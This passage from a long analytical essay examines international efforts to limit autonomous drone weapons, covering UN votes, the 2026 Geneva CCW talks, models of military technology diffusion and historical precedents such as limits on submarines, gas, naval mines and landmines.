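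The Spanish text wasn't binding either. BTW Media describes its main themes as human control over AI systems, clear military command and thorough risk assessment. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* argues that the American and Chinese refusals helped make other countries hesitate. That is plausible, but China had already refused in 2024, and some governments may have hesitated simply because the new text was meant to turn earlier principles into practice.

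The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Governments face this dilemma only if the military gain from letting drones choose their targets outweighs the harm from errors, friendly fire and blame, whether or not the enemy shows restraint. For interceptors, the gain may well outweigh the harm. For drones that hunt infantry, Ukraine apparently did not order more of the weapon it tested near Chasiv Yar, which suggests that the gain was still too small. The dilemma also explains why governments resist a binding ban better than it explains why they refuse to sign a statement that any of them could drop in a crisis.

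### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions don't bind anyone, but they record where governments stand.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
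| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Russia and Belarus voted no every time. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that India and Mali joined them in 2023, while China, Israel, Iran and Turkey abstained. The United States changed its vote in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. The First Committee, which includes every member of the General Assembly, prepares the Assembly's disarmament resolutions. In the committee's October 2026 vote, the United States opposed the resolution alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

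If American views carried much weight, some partners should have changed their votes when the United States did. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records each country's vote that year, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted no or abstained in 2025. Three states moved in the same direction as the United States. Israel went from abstaining to voting no, Burundi from yes to no, and Argentina from yes to abstaining. Eight states that abstained in 2024, including Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states, went the other way and either voted yes or did not vote in 2025. No NATO ally joined the United States in voting no.

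Some of those moves probably happened because the 2025 resolution was weaker than the 2024 one, and so easier for hesitant European states to accept. The 2024 resolution had set up consultations outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* criticizes the 2025 text for merely encouraging "further exchanges" and leaving the main work to the CCW. The American change is more striking because the United States had supported the stronger resolution and then opposed the weaker one.

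A government may vote against a resolution even if it accepts the principle in it. In 2025 the United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, although the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The votes on autonomous weapons mainly show whether a government wants talks about new rules. Few American partners followed the United States when it changed its position on such talks.

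### A week in Geneva

The CCW's previous review conference, in 2021, also failed to agree on a way forward after Russian and American opposition, as Amnesty International UK reported at the time. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements that supporters of a treaty could build on. Their numbers were also growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. During the 2026 conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which is a looser standard.

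Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first formal proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a mandate for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

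Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

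A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. These states then spent two days and a night making concessions, mostly in a closed meeting that Løvold reconstructs.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Mid-October, seven states | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft in 2027 |
| 23 October, Schialer | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
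| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
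| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reports that the conference adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m.

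Løvold blames the United States and Russia together, writing in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result. The United States had wanted a non-binding outcome from the start and, by Løvold's account, helped weaken the text during the week. But its share of the blame is harder to establish than Russia's, because Russia made the final objections and the United States never had to say whether it would have accepted the 2:00 version.

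The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. That committee's mandate specified a convention, though, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an "instrument", so Russia or the United States can argue in 2028 that voluntary guidelines would satisfy it. CCW members have turned a vague mandate into law before. In 2002 they agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and they adopted a binding protocol a year later, but no major power was determined to prevent one at the time.

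The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after the drafting ends. Any of the 128 parties can block it then. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to agree on such rules by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

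Supporters who lose patience could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or write a treaty among themselves, as states did with the Ottawa treaty on landmines. Belgium warned in October that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. The United States and Russia would probably not join a treaty from either route at first.

### Why governments disagree

The United States argues that the laws of war already govern every weapon and that each state should apply them through its own controls. Russia also says existing law is enough, and adds that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In 2023 a Russian diplomat said at the UN that human control was the priority for many delegations, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

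The ICRC replies that existing law doesn't adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. She also stressed that a commander remains accountable for an attack and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

Much of the legal dispute is about whether a judgment made before launch is enough. The United States fairly points out that new wording won't settle every case. But existing law leaves each state to answer the question for itself, and states with autonomous weapons have an interest in a permissive answer.

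Self-interest also affects support for a ban, since a country with no autonomous weapons programme gives up little by backing one. The support of France, Germany and Italy is more informative because all three have arms industries that could build such weapons. But a Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that France, Germany and Britain favoured negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

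At the conference, the United States got roughly the outcome it wanted, more through power than persuasion. It failed to convince many of its allies and would have lost a majority vote.

### What partners buy and how they fight

Governments publish very little of the evidence that would show whether these policies influenced other states. If the policies changed procurement, a defence ministry might create a senior review for weapons at levels 4 and 5, require suppliers to keep an operator in control, or turn down a drone that did not let an operator stay in control. If they changed conduct, the evidence would be in rules of engagement, or in crews leaving an autonomous mode switched off after training with Americans.

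Britain comes closest to the American model. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI that applies across its forces. But the directive grew out of the ministry's own 2022 policy, which predates the Political Declaration. Britain's legal reviews of new weapons also have a separate basis in the First Additional Protocol.

China, by contrast, is a large buyer outside American influence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese armed forces issued since 2022. Hiebert reports that they found prototypes of AI meant to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to "identify and strike targets". These findings show what China wants its machines to be able to do, but not who would approve the strikes.

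The table compares three rivals of the United States with four states that have close ties to it. The last column covers only attacks on people or vehicles, so it leaves out weapons that attack radars, such as the Harpy.

| State | 2023 declaration | Published rules on approving autonomous weapons | Use at level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Endorsed | General rules for military AI | None documented |
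| Israel | Endorsed | None | None documented |
| Turkey | Endorsed | None | Alleged for Turkish-made drones in Libya, 2020 |
| Ukraine | Endorsed | None | Reported in 2024, and in 2026 with unspecified targets |
| China | Did not endorse | None | None documented |
| Russia | Did not endorse | None | Suspected in 2026 |
| Iran | Did not endorse | None | None documented |

The last column doesn't show the difference between American partners and rivals that we would expect if American policy had shaped conduct. The best-supported report of level 5 drones hunting people concerns Ukraine, which depends heavily on American support, while nobody has documented such an attack by Iran. Ukraine and Russia have probably gone furthest because they are fighting each other under heavy jamming. American policy may still have had a modest effect, since the comparison covers only seven states and armies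 keep secrets.

This comparison might miss any influence the policies have through manufacturers. A company can avoid the Pentagon's senior review by selling a drone with no autonomous mode, and may then sell the same drone to foreign customers. Horowitz complains that misreadings of the directive discourage developers from pursuing projects it permits, which suggests that the policy affects what companies build. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also affects what they export.

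### Other reasons for restraint

Most armed forces still involve people in decisions to use lethal force. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but that armies had not adopted them widely, according to ABC News. This restraint would be evidence of American influence only if it were less likely without that influence, and it has other good explanations.

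Whatever U.S. policy was, armies would hesitate to delegate lethal decisions to drones because commanders need reliable weapons and face legal liability, and because recognition software makes errors. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which armies will delegate first and when.

If law or American example were the main restraint, armed groups that ignore both should have moved to levels 4 and 5 before states did, yet no level 5 attack by such a group has been documented. Technical limits and the ease of using pilots or preset coordinates explain this absence better. The comparison is imperfect because armies have more access to advanced software than most insurgents, but it shows that similar restraint can exist without any policy.

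Law probably matters more when officials decide what to admit. Both law and the American directive may matter more when accurate software removes the practical reasons for caution, but neither has been tested under those conditions on a large scale.

A state could also follow American policy fully and still kill civilians with piloted drones. NPR reports that the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. There is little evidence of autonomous targeting in that war.

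### Norms made by practice

If declarations have changed conduct so little, the standard for human control may come from military practice instead. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has argued since 2018 with Hendrik Huelss and other co-authors that armed forces make norms by developing, testing and using weapons. In their account, what operators do every day comes to seem normal, and governments later treat it as acceptable. Bode and Tom Watts applied this argument to air defence systems. Over several decades, these systems had reduced some operators to approving a machine's recommendations within seconds, without any public decision that so small a role was enough.

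If the argument is right, official rules should make exceptions for weapons already in service, and they do. The American directive exempts supervised defences of the kind that warships have carried since 1980, and even the ICRC's proposals would allow weapons that attack military radars. Another possible reason for both exceptions is that these weapons pose less danger to civilians.

Terminal guidance is better evidence for Bode and co-authors' view. On thousands of occasions, crews using it have given up the chance to abort a strike. This became part of how FPV drones work without any major government having to announce that the chance was dispensable. The expectation that a person can intervene until the last moment has weakened as crews have used terminal guidance.

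Practice can also strengthen a norm. The same crews choose a target by eye before they lock on, so each strike also makes it more normal for a person to choose. A practice doesn't necessarily spread from one kind of target to another, either. Harpy has been used against radars for some thirty years without making autonomous attacks on infantry routine. If daily use outweighs declarations, current practice at the front supports, at least for now, the most important part of the human-control norm, which is that a person chooses the target.

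The theory becomes circular if whatever armies do counts as the norm, because no army could then break it. Bode's distinction between what is normal and what people consider appropriate avoids this, but it requires evidence of both. The Turkish denials over the Kargu-2 suggest that autonomous attacks are still considered inappropriate, while Mykhailo Fedorov's openness about the tests in Crimea suggests the opposite. One former minister's candour doesn't establish a new standard, but the evidence for one would be stronger if serving commanders began to report level 5 attacks as openly as they now publish their crews' hits, and other governments didn't comment on the reports.

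## What models of weapons diffusion predict

If daily use shapes the norm, it matters which armies get autonomous drones and how soon. Researchers have several models for such questions, all concerning capability diffusion, the spread of the means to use a weapon rather than the practice of using it.

### Cost and organisational change

Adoption-capacity theory, from Horowitz's 2010 book *The diffusion of military power*, predicts that a new way of fighting spreads more slowly when it costs more or requires an army to make larger changes to its recruitment, training and doctrine. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and whether the technology also has commercial uses.

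Expensive innovations favour rich states, but an innovation that requires major organisational change can put those states at a disadvantage, because smaller and younger forces often find it easier to reorganise. A state that doesn't adopt an innovation can look for an ally, develop a way to counter it or stay neutral.

Horowitz tested the theory on carriers, nuclear weapons, suicide bombing and battleships. The last two rows of the table apply it to drones.

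| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Few navies, while most preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | A few states, while many others relied on the United States |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA |
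| Terminal guidance | Low | Low | Ukraine and Russia, on many of their drones |
| Level 5 drones hunting people or vehicles | Low | High | Tests by Ukraine and probably Russia |

The dreadnought battleship shows how an innovation can hurt the leader. According to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, it helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

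Organisational capacity is harder to measure than cost. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used age, reasoning that organisations become rigid as they get older. Andrea and Mauro Gilli replied in an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size was a better measure. A small, old group is rigid if judged by age but flexible if judged by size, so the theory can make opposite predictions about it.

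Terminal guidance should spread easily on this theory, because it runs on commercial parts, crews learn it in a day at most, and the pilot's job stays much the same. Its price is uncertain. The Fourth Law says its module costs $50 to $100, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives $300. On a $500 drone, a $300 module has to raise the hit rate by 60% to pay for itself, for example from 15% to 24%. Jajcay's team, which already hit 43% of the time, would need 69%. CSIS's interviewees suggested a hit rate of 75%, which would exceed both thresholds, though the second only narrowly.

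Level 5 may add little to the price of a drone, but it requires much more of the army, which has to test the software against decoys, decide where drones may search and keep friendly troops out of those areas. Pilots may also resist it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) lists threats to the status of an elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots, among the obstacles to adoption. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to Steckler. A force built around them might be slow to replace them.

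The theory therefore predicts that level 2 will spread quickly and level 5 slowly, as has happened so far. It is less accurate about who adopts first. It predicts that a cheap but disruptive innovation should favour small, flexible organisations, as suicide bombing did. Yet there is no documented level 5 attack by an armed group, and the two forces that have probably gone furthest are large national armies.

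### Supporting systems

The Gillis made a more sceptical forecast about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that building advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that manufacturers can't easily borrow from other fields, and that using them takes further organisation and infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and large combat drones, so they concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

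Their article in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), gave general readers more detail. They compared counting a country's drones without looking at what supports them to counting trains without looking at the railway. Most countries had no communications satellites and so couldn't fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. France spent about 15 years trying to build long-range surveillance drones before it bought American ones. Iraq's first drone strike killed its own soldiers. For terrorists, mortars and car bombs were more cost-effective than drones.

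Several of these judgments now look wrong. The Gillis cited Turkey's failure to build an equivalent of the American Predator as evidence that other countries were not catching up. By 2021 Turkey was the world's largest supplier of military drones, according to UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*. The Gillis also thought drone warfare between states would not be viable in the near future, but four years later Azerbaijan used drones heavily against Armenia. Hundreds of armed groups now attack with drones. Lawfare describes an engineer with a rebel force in Myanmar who can build drones in a cave, using 3D printing, parts from Chinese commercial drones and advice from online chat rooms.

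The forecast failed mainly because it was based on the Predator and its successor, the Reaper. A small drone needs far less support, and civilian industry had already developed much of what it does need, including cameras, batteries and free autopilot software. Mistakes are also more affordable with cheap drones, because an army that loses an FPV drone while learning to fly it loses about $500, far less than the price of a Reaper.

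Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann made a similar mistake in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), which predicted that drones would not be decisive in wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. Air defences and jammers bring down many drones in Ukraine, but the army that loses them launches more. By July 2025, Horowitz and two different co-authors saw a turning point in recent Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations, according to CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025).

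Owning supporting systems still matters, even when an army can rent them. Ukraine would not have been exposed to Starshield's new speed restrictions if it had used its own satellites.

The Gillis' argument also applies better to autonomy than to airframes. A drone that searches for targets needs labelled images, realistic tests and engineers who can retrain the software. Civilian industry supplies only some of this, since few companies have reason to collect pictures of camouflaged tanks. Even the United States is short of usable data. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI project, who said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered and unlabelled. On the small computers that drones can carry, the best object-detection models also perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Ukraine is better placed because it has Delta, its battlefield management system.

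But this barrier mostly delays the first few adopters. Once developers have trained recognition software, others can copy it if they get hold of an unencrypted version, as Ukraine apparently did with the Molniya wrecks.

### Who acquired armed drones

In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz used the first systematic dataset of drone proliferation to test statistically whether states acquire drones because they want them or because they can get them. States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

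Chinese exports changed which countries could buy armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the same period, the United States sold armed drones only to France.

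Over those nine years, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. Acquisition was still uncommon overall. Eighteen of roughly 190 countries acquired armed drones for the first time, or about 1% of countries a year.

The researchers, who published a fuller statistical study in 2022, attribute much of the gap to export rules. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, the United States restricted exports of drones able to carry more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. China was not a formal member and said its export models fell just under the limit. The best evidence that Chinese supply made a difference is that Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought Chinese armed drones after the United States refused their requests for American ones.

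The effect of regime type therefore seems to depend on who is selling. In the 2017 study, both autocracies and democracies developed armed programmes more often than mixed regimes did. After China entered the market, the main difference was between democracies and all other regimes. The comparison is rough, because developing a programme is different from buying a finished drone, but it suggests that the eightfold gap may not be permanent. The United States loosened its interpretation of the 1987 rules in July 2020, which made sales to democracies easier.

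Turkey's entry had a similar effect on supply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) identified 84 transfers of military drones to Africa between 1995 and September 2023, 51 of them after the start of 2020. Many of the recent transfers involved armed Bayraktar TB2s.

In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed examined 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor that a group would start using drones, ahead of sponsorship by Iran. Drug-trafficking groups and groups with more intensive patterns of attack were also more likely to adopt them.

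Applied to autonomy, these studies suggest that threatened states with strong technology sectors will adopt it first and that a new exporter could then sharply speed up its spread. Ukraine fits the first prediction well. The second has not happened yet, but if a large exporter started selling cheap drones with a reliable, unlocked level 5 mode, buyers might appear as suddenly as they did for Chinese armed drones after 2011.

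### Imitation and the S-curve

New commercial products often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential buyers remain. The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave a standard equation for this in 1969. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the rate of new adoption is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The coefficient p measures how readily buyers adopt independently of one another, and q measures how strongly existing users draw in others. The factor 1 − F is the share who have not yet adopted. Imitation overtakes independent adoption once qF exceeds p, or equivalently, once F exceeds p/q.

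Suppose 100 armies will eventually adopt some weapon, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4. These figures are invented.

| Armies that have adopted | Years since the start | New adopters per year | Share of new adoption due to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 80% |
| 50 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 95% |
| 90 | 14.4 | 3.7 | 97% |

Imitation accounts for half of new adoption when only 2 or 3 of the 100 armies have the weapon. After ten years, 59 armies would have it, compared with about 10 without imitation (q = 0).

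Armies can imitate only what they can see working. The damage from Russia's fibre-optic drones was easy to see, and Ukraine, Hezbollah and the FLA all copied the idea. The level 5 test near Chasiv Yar was not filmed and went unreported for two years, so other armies had little to imitate, which is close to the case where q is zero. A well-documented success could change this quickly, especially with footage from a second drone.

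The curve describes how armed drones spread better than it explains why. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2019, the number of states with armed drones rose from 3 to 21. If all 193 UN members eventually adopt them and imitation drove all the growth, the imitation coefficient, q, is about 0.23 a year. But 11 of the 18 newcomers bought from China, so some of the growth attributed to imitation came from the arrival of a new seller. A forecast based on the curve would also have depended on no other large seller appearing, and Turkey became one soon afterward.

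For level 5, the equation is even weaker, because the forecaster has to choose the number of eventual adopters and the equation can't help with that choice. If every army will one day let drones hunt people, the present figures put the world at the very start of the adoption curve. But if most will refuse, or will find that pilots work better, most of the adoption may already have happened.

### Why large militaries struggle with AI

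Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's experience with aircraft carriers. The British invented the carrier in 1918 but at first saw its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield.

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes something similar with drones. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow, to give the pilots extra surveillance. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, partly because junior leaders had few ways to report that it was failing.

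The Pentagon started its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of drones, mostly Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The money came through the separate services, so the team had to use the services' existing contracts, and different offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its warhead. Troops also received the new drones without any doctrine for using them.

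Steckler groups such obstacles into eight kinds, covering technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and oversight. Interviews and personal experience can show that each kind exists, but not how much delay it causes.

The same military has absorbed other systems quickly. The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in less than a year. Image recognition let Maven, a system that helps staff find and process targets, handle 1,000 targets a day, up from under 100. Adding the language model Claude raised that to 5,000, according to an official Steckler cites. Adoption-capacity theory can explain the difference. Planners can use LUCAS much like a slow, cheap missile, and Maven speeds up work that targeting staff already do. Replicator and the Shadow required units to reorganise around new machines.

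War removes many of these obstacles, and Ukraine is the best test of what remains. Ukraine cut the time needed to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its commanders at first dismissed FPV and fibre-optic drones as crude, but changed their minds when Russia gained an advantage. Ukraine still does not use level 5 widely, which suggests that bureaucracy and habit are not the main things delaying it. Steckler's explanation is that people still outperform the autonomous systems available.

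That makes recognition errors a better explanation than organisational resistance for the lag in full autonomy, at least in Ukraine. In the United States, both probably matter. Cheap drones spread quickly for other reasons. Low prices and commercial parts made them affordable, war gave armies an urgent reason to buy them, and China and Turkey sold larger armed models to states that the United States had refused to supply. Adoption-capacity theory accounts for the effect of price, and the statistical studies account for the effects of threats and sellers. The Gillis' argument explains little of this speed, but it helps explain why autonomous targeting is harder to acquire than the drone that carries it.

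### Owning a weapon and deciding how to use it

All these models predict who will have a weapon. Suppose two armies each buy 1,000 of the same drone, which has a level 2 mode and a level 5 mode. One army locks the level 5 mode and the other uses it every day. A dataset of drone owners would record the two armies as identical adopters, and the Bass equation would add both to F, although only the first has kept the human-control norm.

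Splitting the data by level of delegation would help, but armies don't publish which mode each crew used. Researchers would also need to know why an army was holding back. Steckler lists the time people take to approve strikes as a barrier to adoption. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Outsiders can't easily tell a commander who delays because a person ought to judge the target from one who is waiting for paperwork.

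Horowitz now puts more weight on how armies use AI. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he says that AI could be in every military system within a decade, and that debates often miss where, how and for what purpose it is used. He also describes research with Lauren Kahn on automation bias, the tendency to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people with more knowledge judged it more accurately.

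If soldiers follow the same pattern, human control could weaken just as an army becomes comfortable with its first level 3 drones. Operators would still press the button for each strike, but they would check fewer of the pictures. More training might correct this within a few years, but none of the models includes a variable for it.

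## When past limits on weapons held and when they failed

Models of acquisition can't show whether an army will refrain from using a weapon it already owns, but history offers some evidence, because states have often agreed to ban weapons or limit their use. Some of these agreements survived a world war, while others barely lasted a month. Seven cases raise most of the problems that a rule on autonomous drones would face.

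### Merchant ships and cities

In 1914 a warship could lawfully sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to stop and search it and get the crew to safety. Submarines could hardly do this, because they had no room for another ship's crew and were easy to ram or shoot once they surfaced.

German submarine captains mostly obeyed the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning at first, as Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made the rule more dangerous to follow. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It limited these attacks at times after American protests, then dropped all limits in early 1917. The United States entered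 the war that April.

Governments restated the rule against submarines attacking merchant ships without warning in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to follow it in September 1939, but within weeks he allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after Pearl Harbor. The rule was specific and breaches were easy to see, but it failed because a submarine that obeyed it had to give up concealment, its main advantage.

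Limits on bombing cities lasted somewhat longer. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended, and Poland could barely retaliate.

Britain and Germany treated each other more carefully. Hitler reserved for himself any decision to bomb cities in reprisal. British crews attacked ships and, after Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, railways and oil plants in Germany, though their aim was so poor that people on the ground probably noticed little restraint. On 24 August 1940, German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany began the Blitz, and neither side returned to the old limits. The rule depended on what a crew was aiming at, which the other side couldn't see. Some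 strategists had also disputed the rule for years, arguing that the threat to bomb cities would deter or shorten wars.

### Gas in two world wars

In 1899 states agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain and France retaliated with gas. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead.

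A protocol signed in 1925 again banned the use of gas, although many states reserved the right to retaliate with it. Every major power stockpiled gas in the Second World War, but none used it on any significant scale against an enemy that could retaliate in kind. Japan used it against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

In 1915 gas might have broken the stalemate. The main change by 1939 was that generals knew troops with masks would mostly survive and the enemy would retaliate. Leaders could also keep gas in central depots, whereas bomber crews had to interpret their orders over a dark city. The economist Thomas Schelling added that "no gas" is a limit enemies can agree on without talking, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

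The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and set up inspections. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. Syria's government nevertheless used gas on people who had no masks and no way to retaliate.

### Naval mines after 1907

An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, so nobody chooses the victim. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, loose mines kept sinking Chinese fishing and coastal trading boats, killing hundreds of people. In response, the Hague conference of 1907 adopted what was probably the first treaty on a weapon that attacks by itself.

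Under the treaty, a drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour after the crew that laid it lost control of it, and a moored mine as soon as it broke loose. States could not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping. They had to warn ships of danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

The treaty banned laying mines solely to block trade, so a navy could escape the ban by claiming any second purpose. It could also delay warning ships about its mines by citing military need. The treaty applied only if every country in the war had joined, and Russia had not. Both sides laid mines in huge numbers in the First World War, including about 70,000 that the United States and Britain laid across the northern North Sea in 1918. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which arguably fell outside the treaty because they explode without contact.

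The duty to warn ships about mines lasted better. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about a minefield that killed more than 40 British sailors. In 1986 it faulted the United States for not giving notice of mines off Nicaragua. Navies still have mines that select target ships without human input. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) lists them with the Phalanx gun and the Patriot system as weapons that fit the American definition of autonomy but caused no global concern for decades.

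The 1907 rules resemble Carey's proposal for limits on a drone's area and flying time. They suggest that armies will much more readily accept a duty to announce where they have put such weapons than a limit on where they can put them.

### Three modern bans

States have tried both restricting the use of land mines and banning them. A 1980 protocol to the CCW allowed mines but required armies to protect civilians from them, for example by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When campaigners asked the CCW for a ban in 1995, only 14 states supported one. The CCW works by consensus, so supporters pursued a ban outside it, and in December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 53 million of them. The United States, Russia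 and China never joined.

The ban clearly did better than the earlier rules, but part of the difference comes from which governments joined. After the Cold War, many governments were giving up mines they did not expect to need.

Some of them now expect to need mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Of the six European NATO members that border Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now plans to acquire a million, according to Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal above all to new assessments of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine.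 It also cites political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finnish demography and economics.

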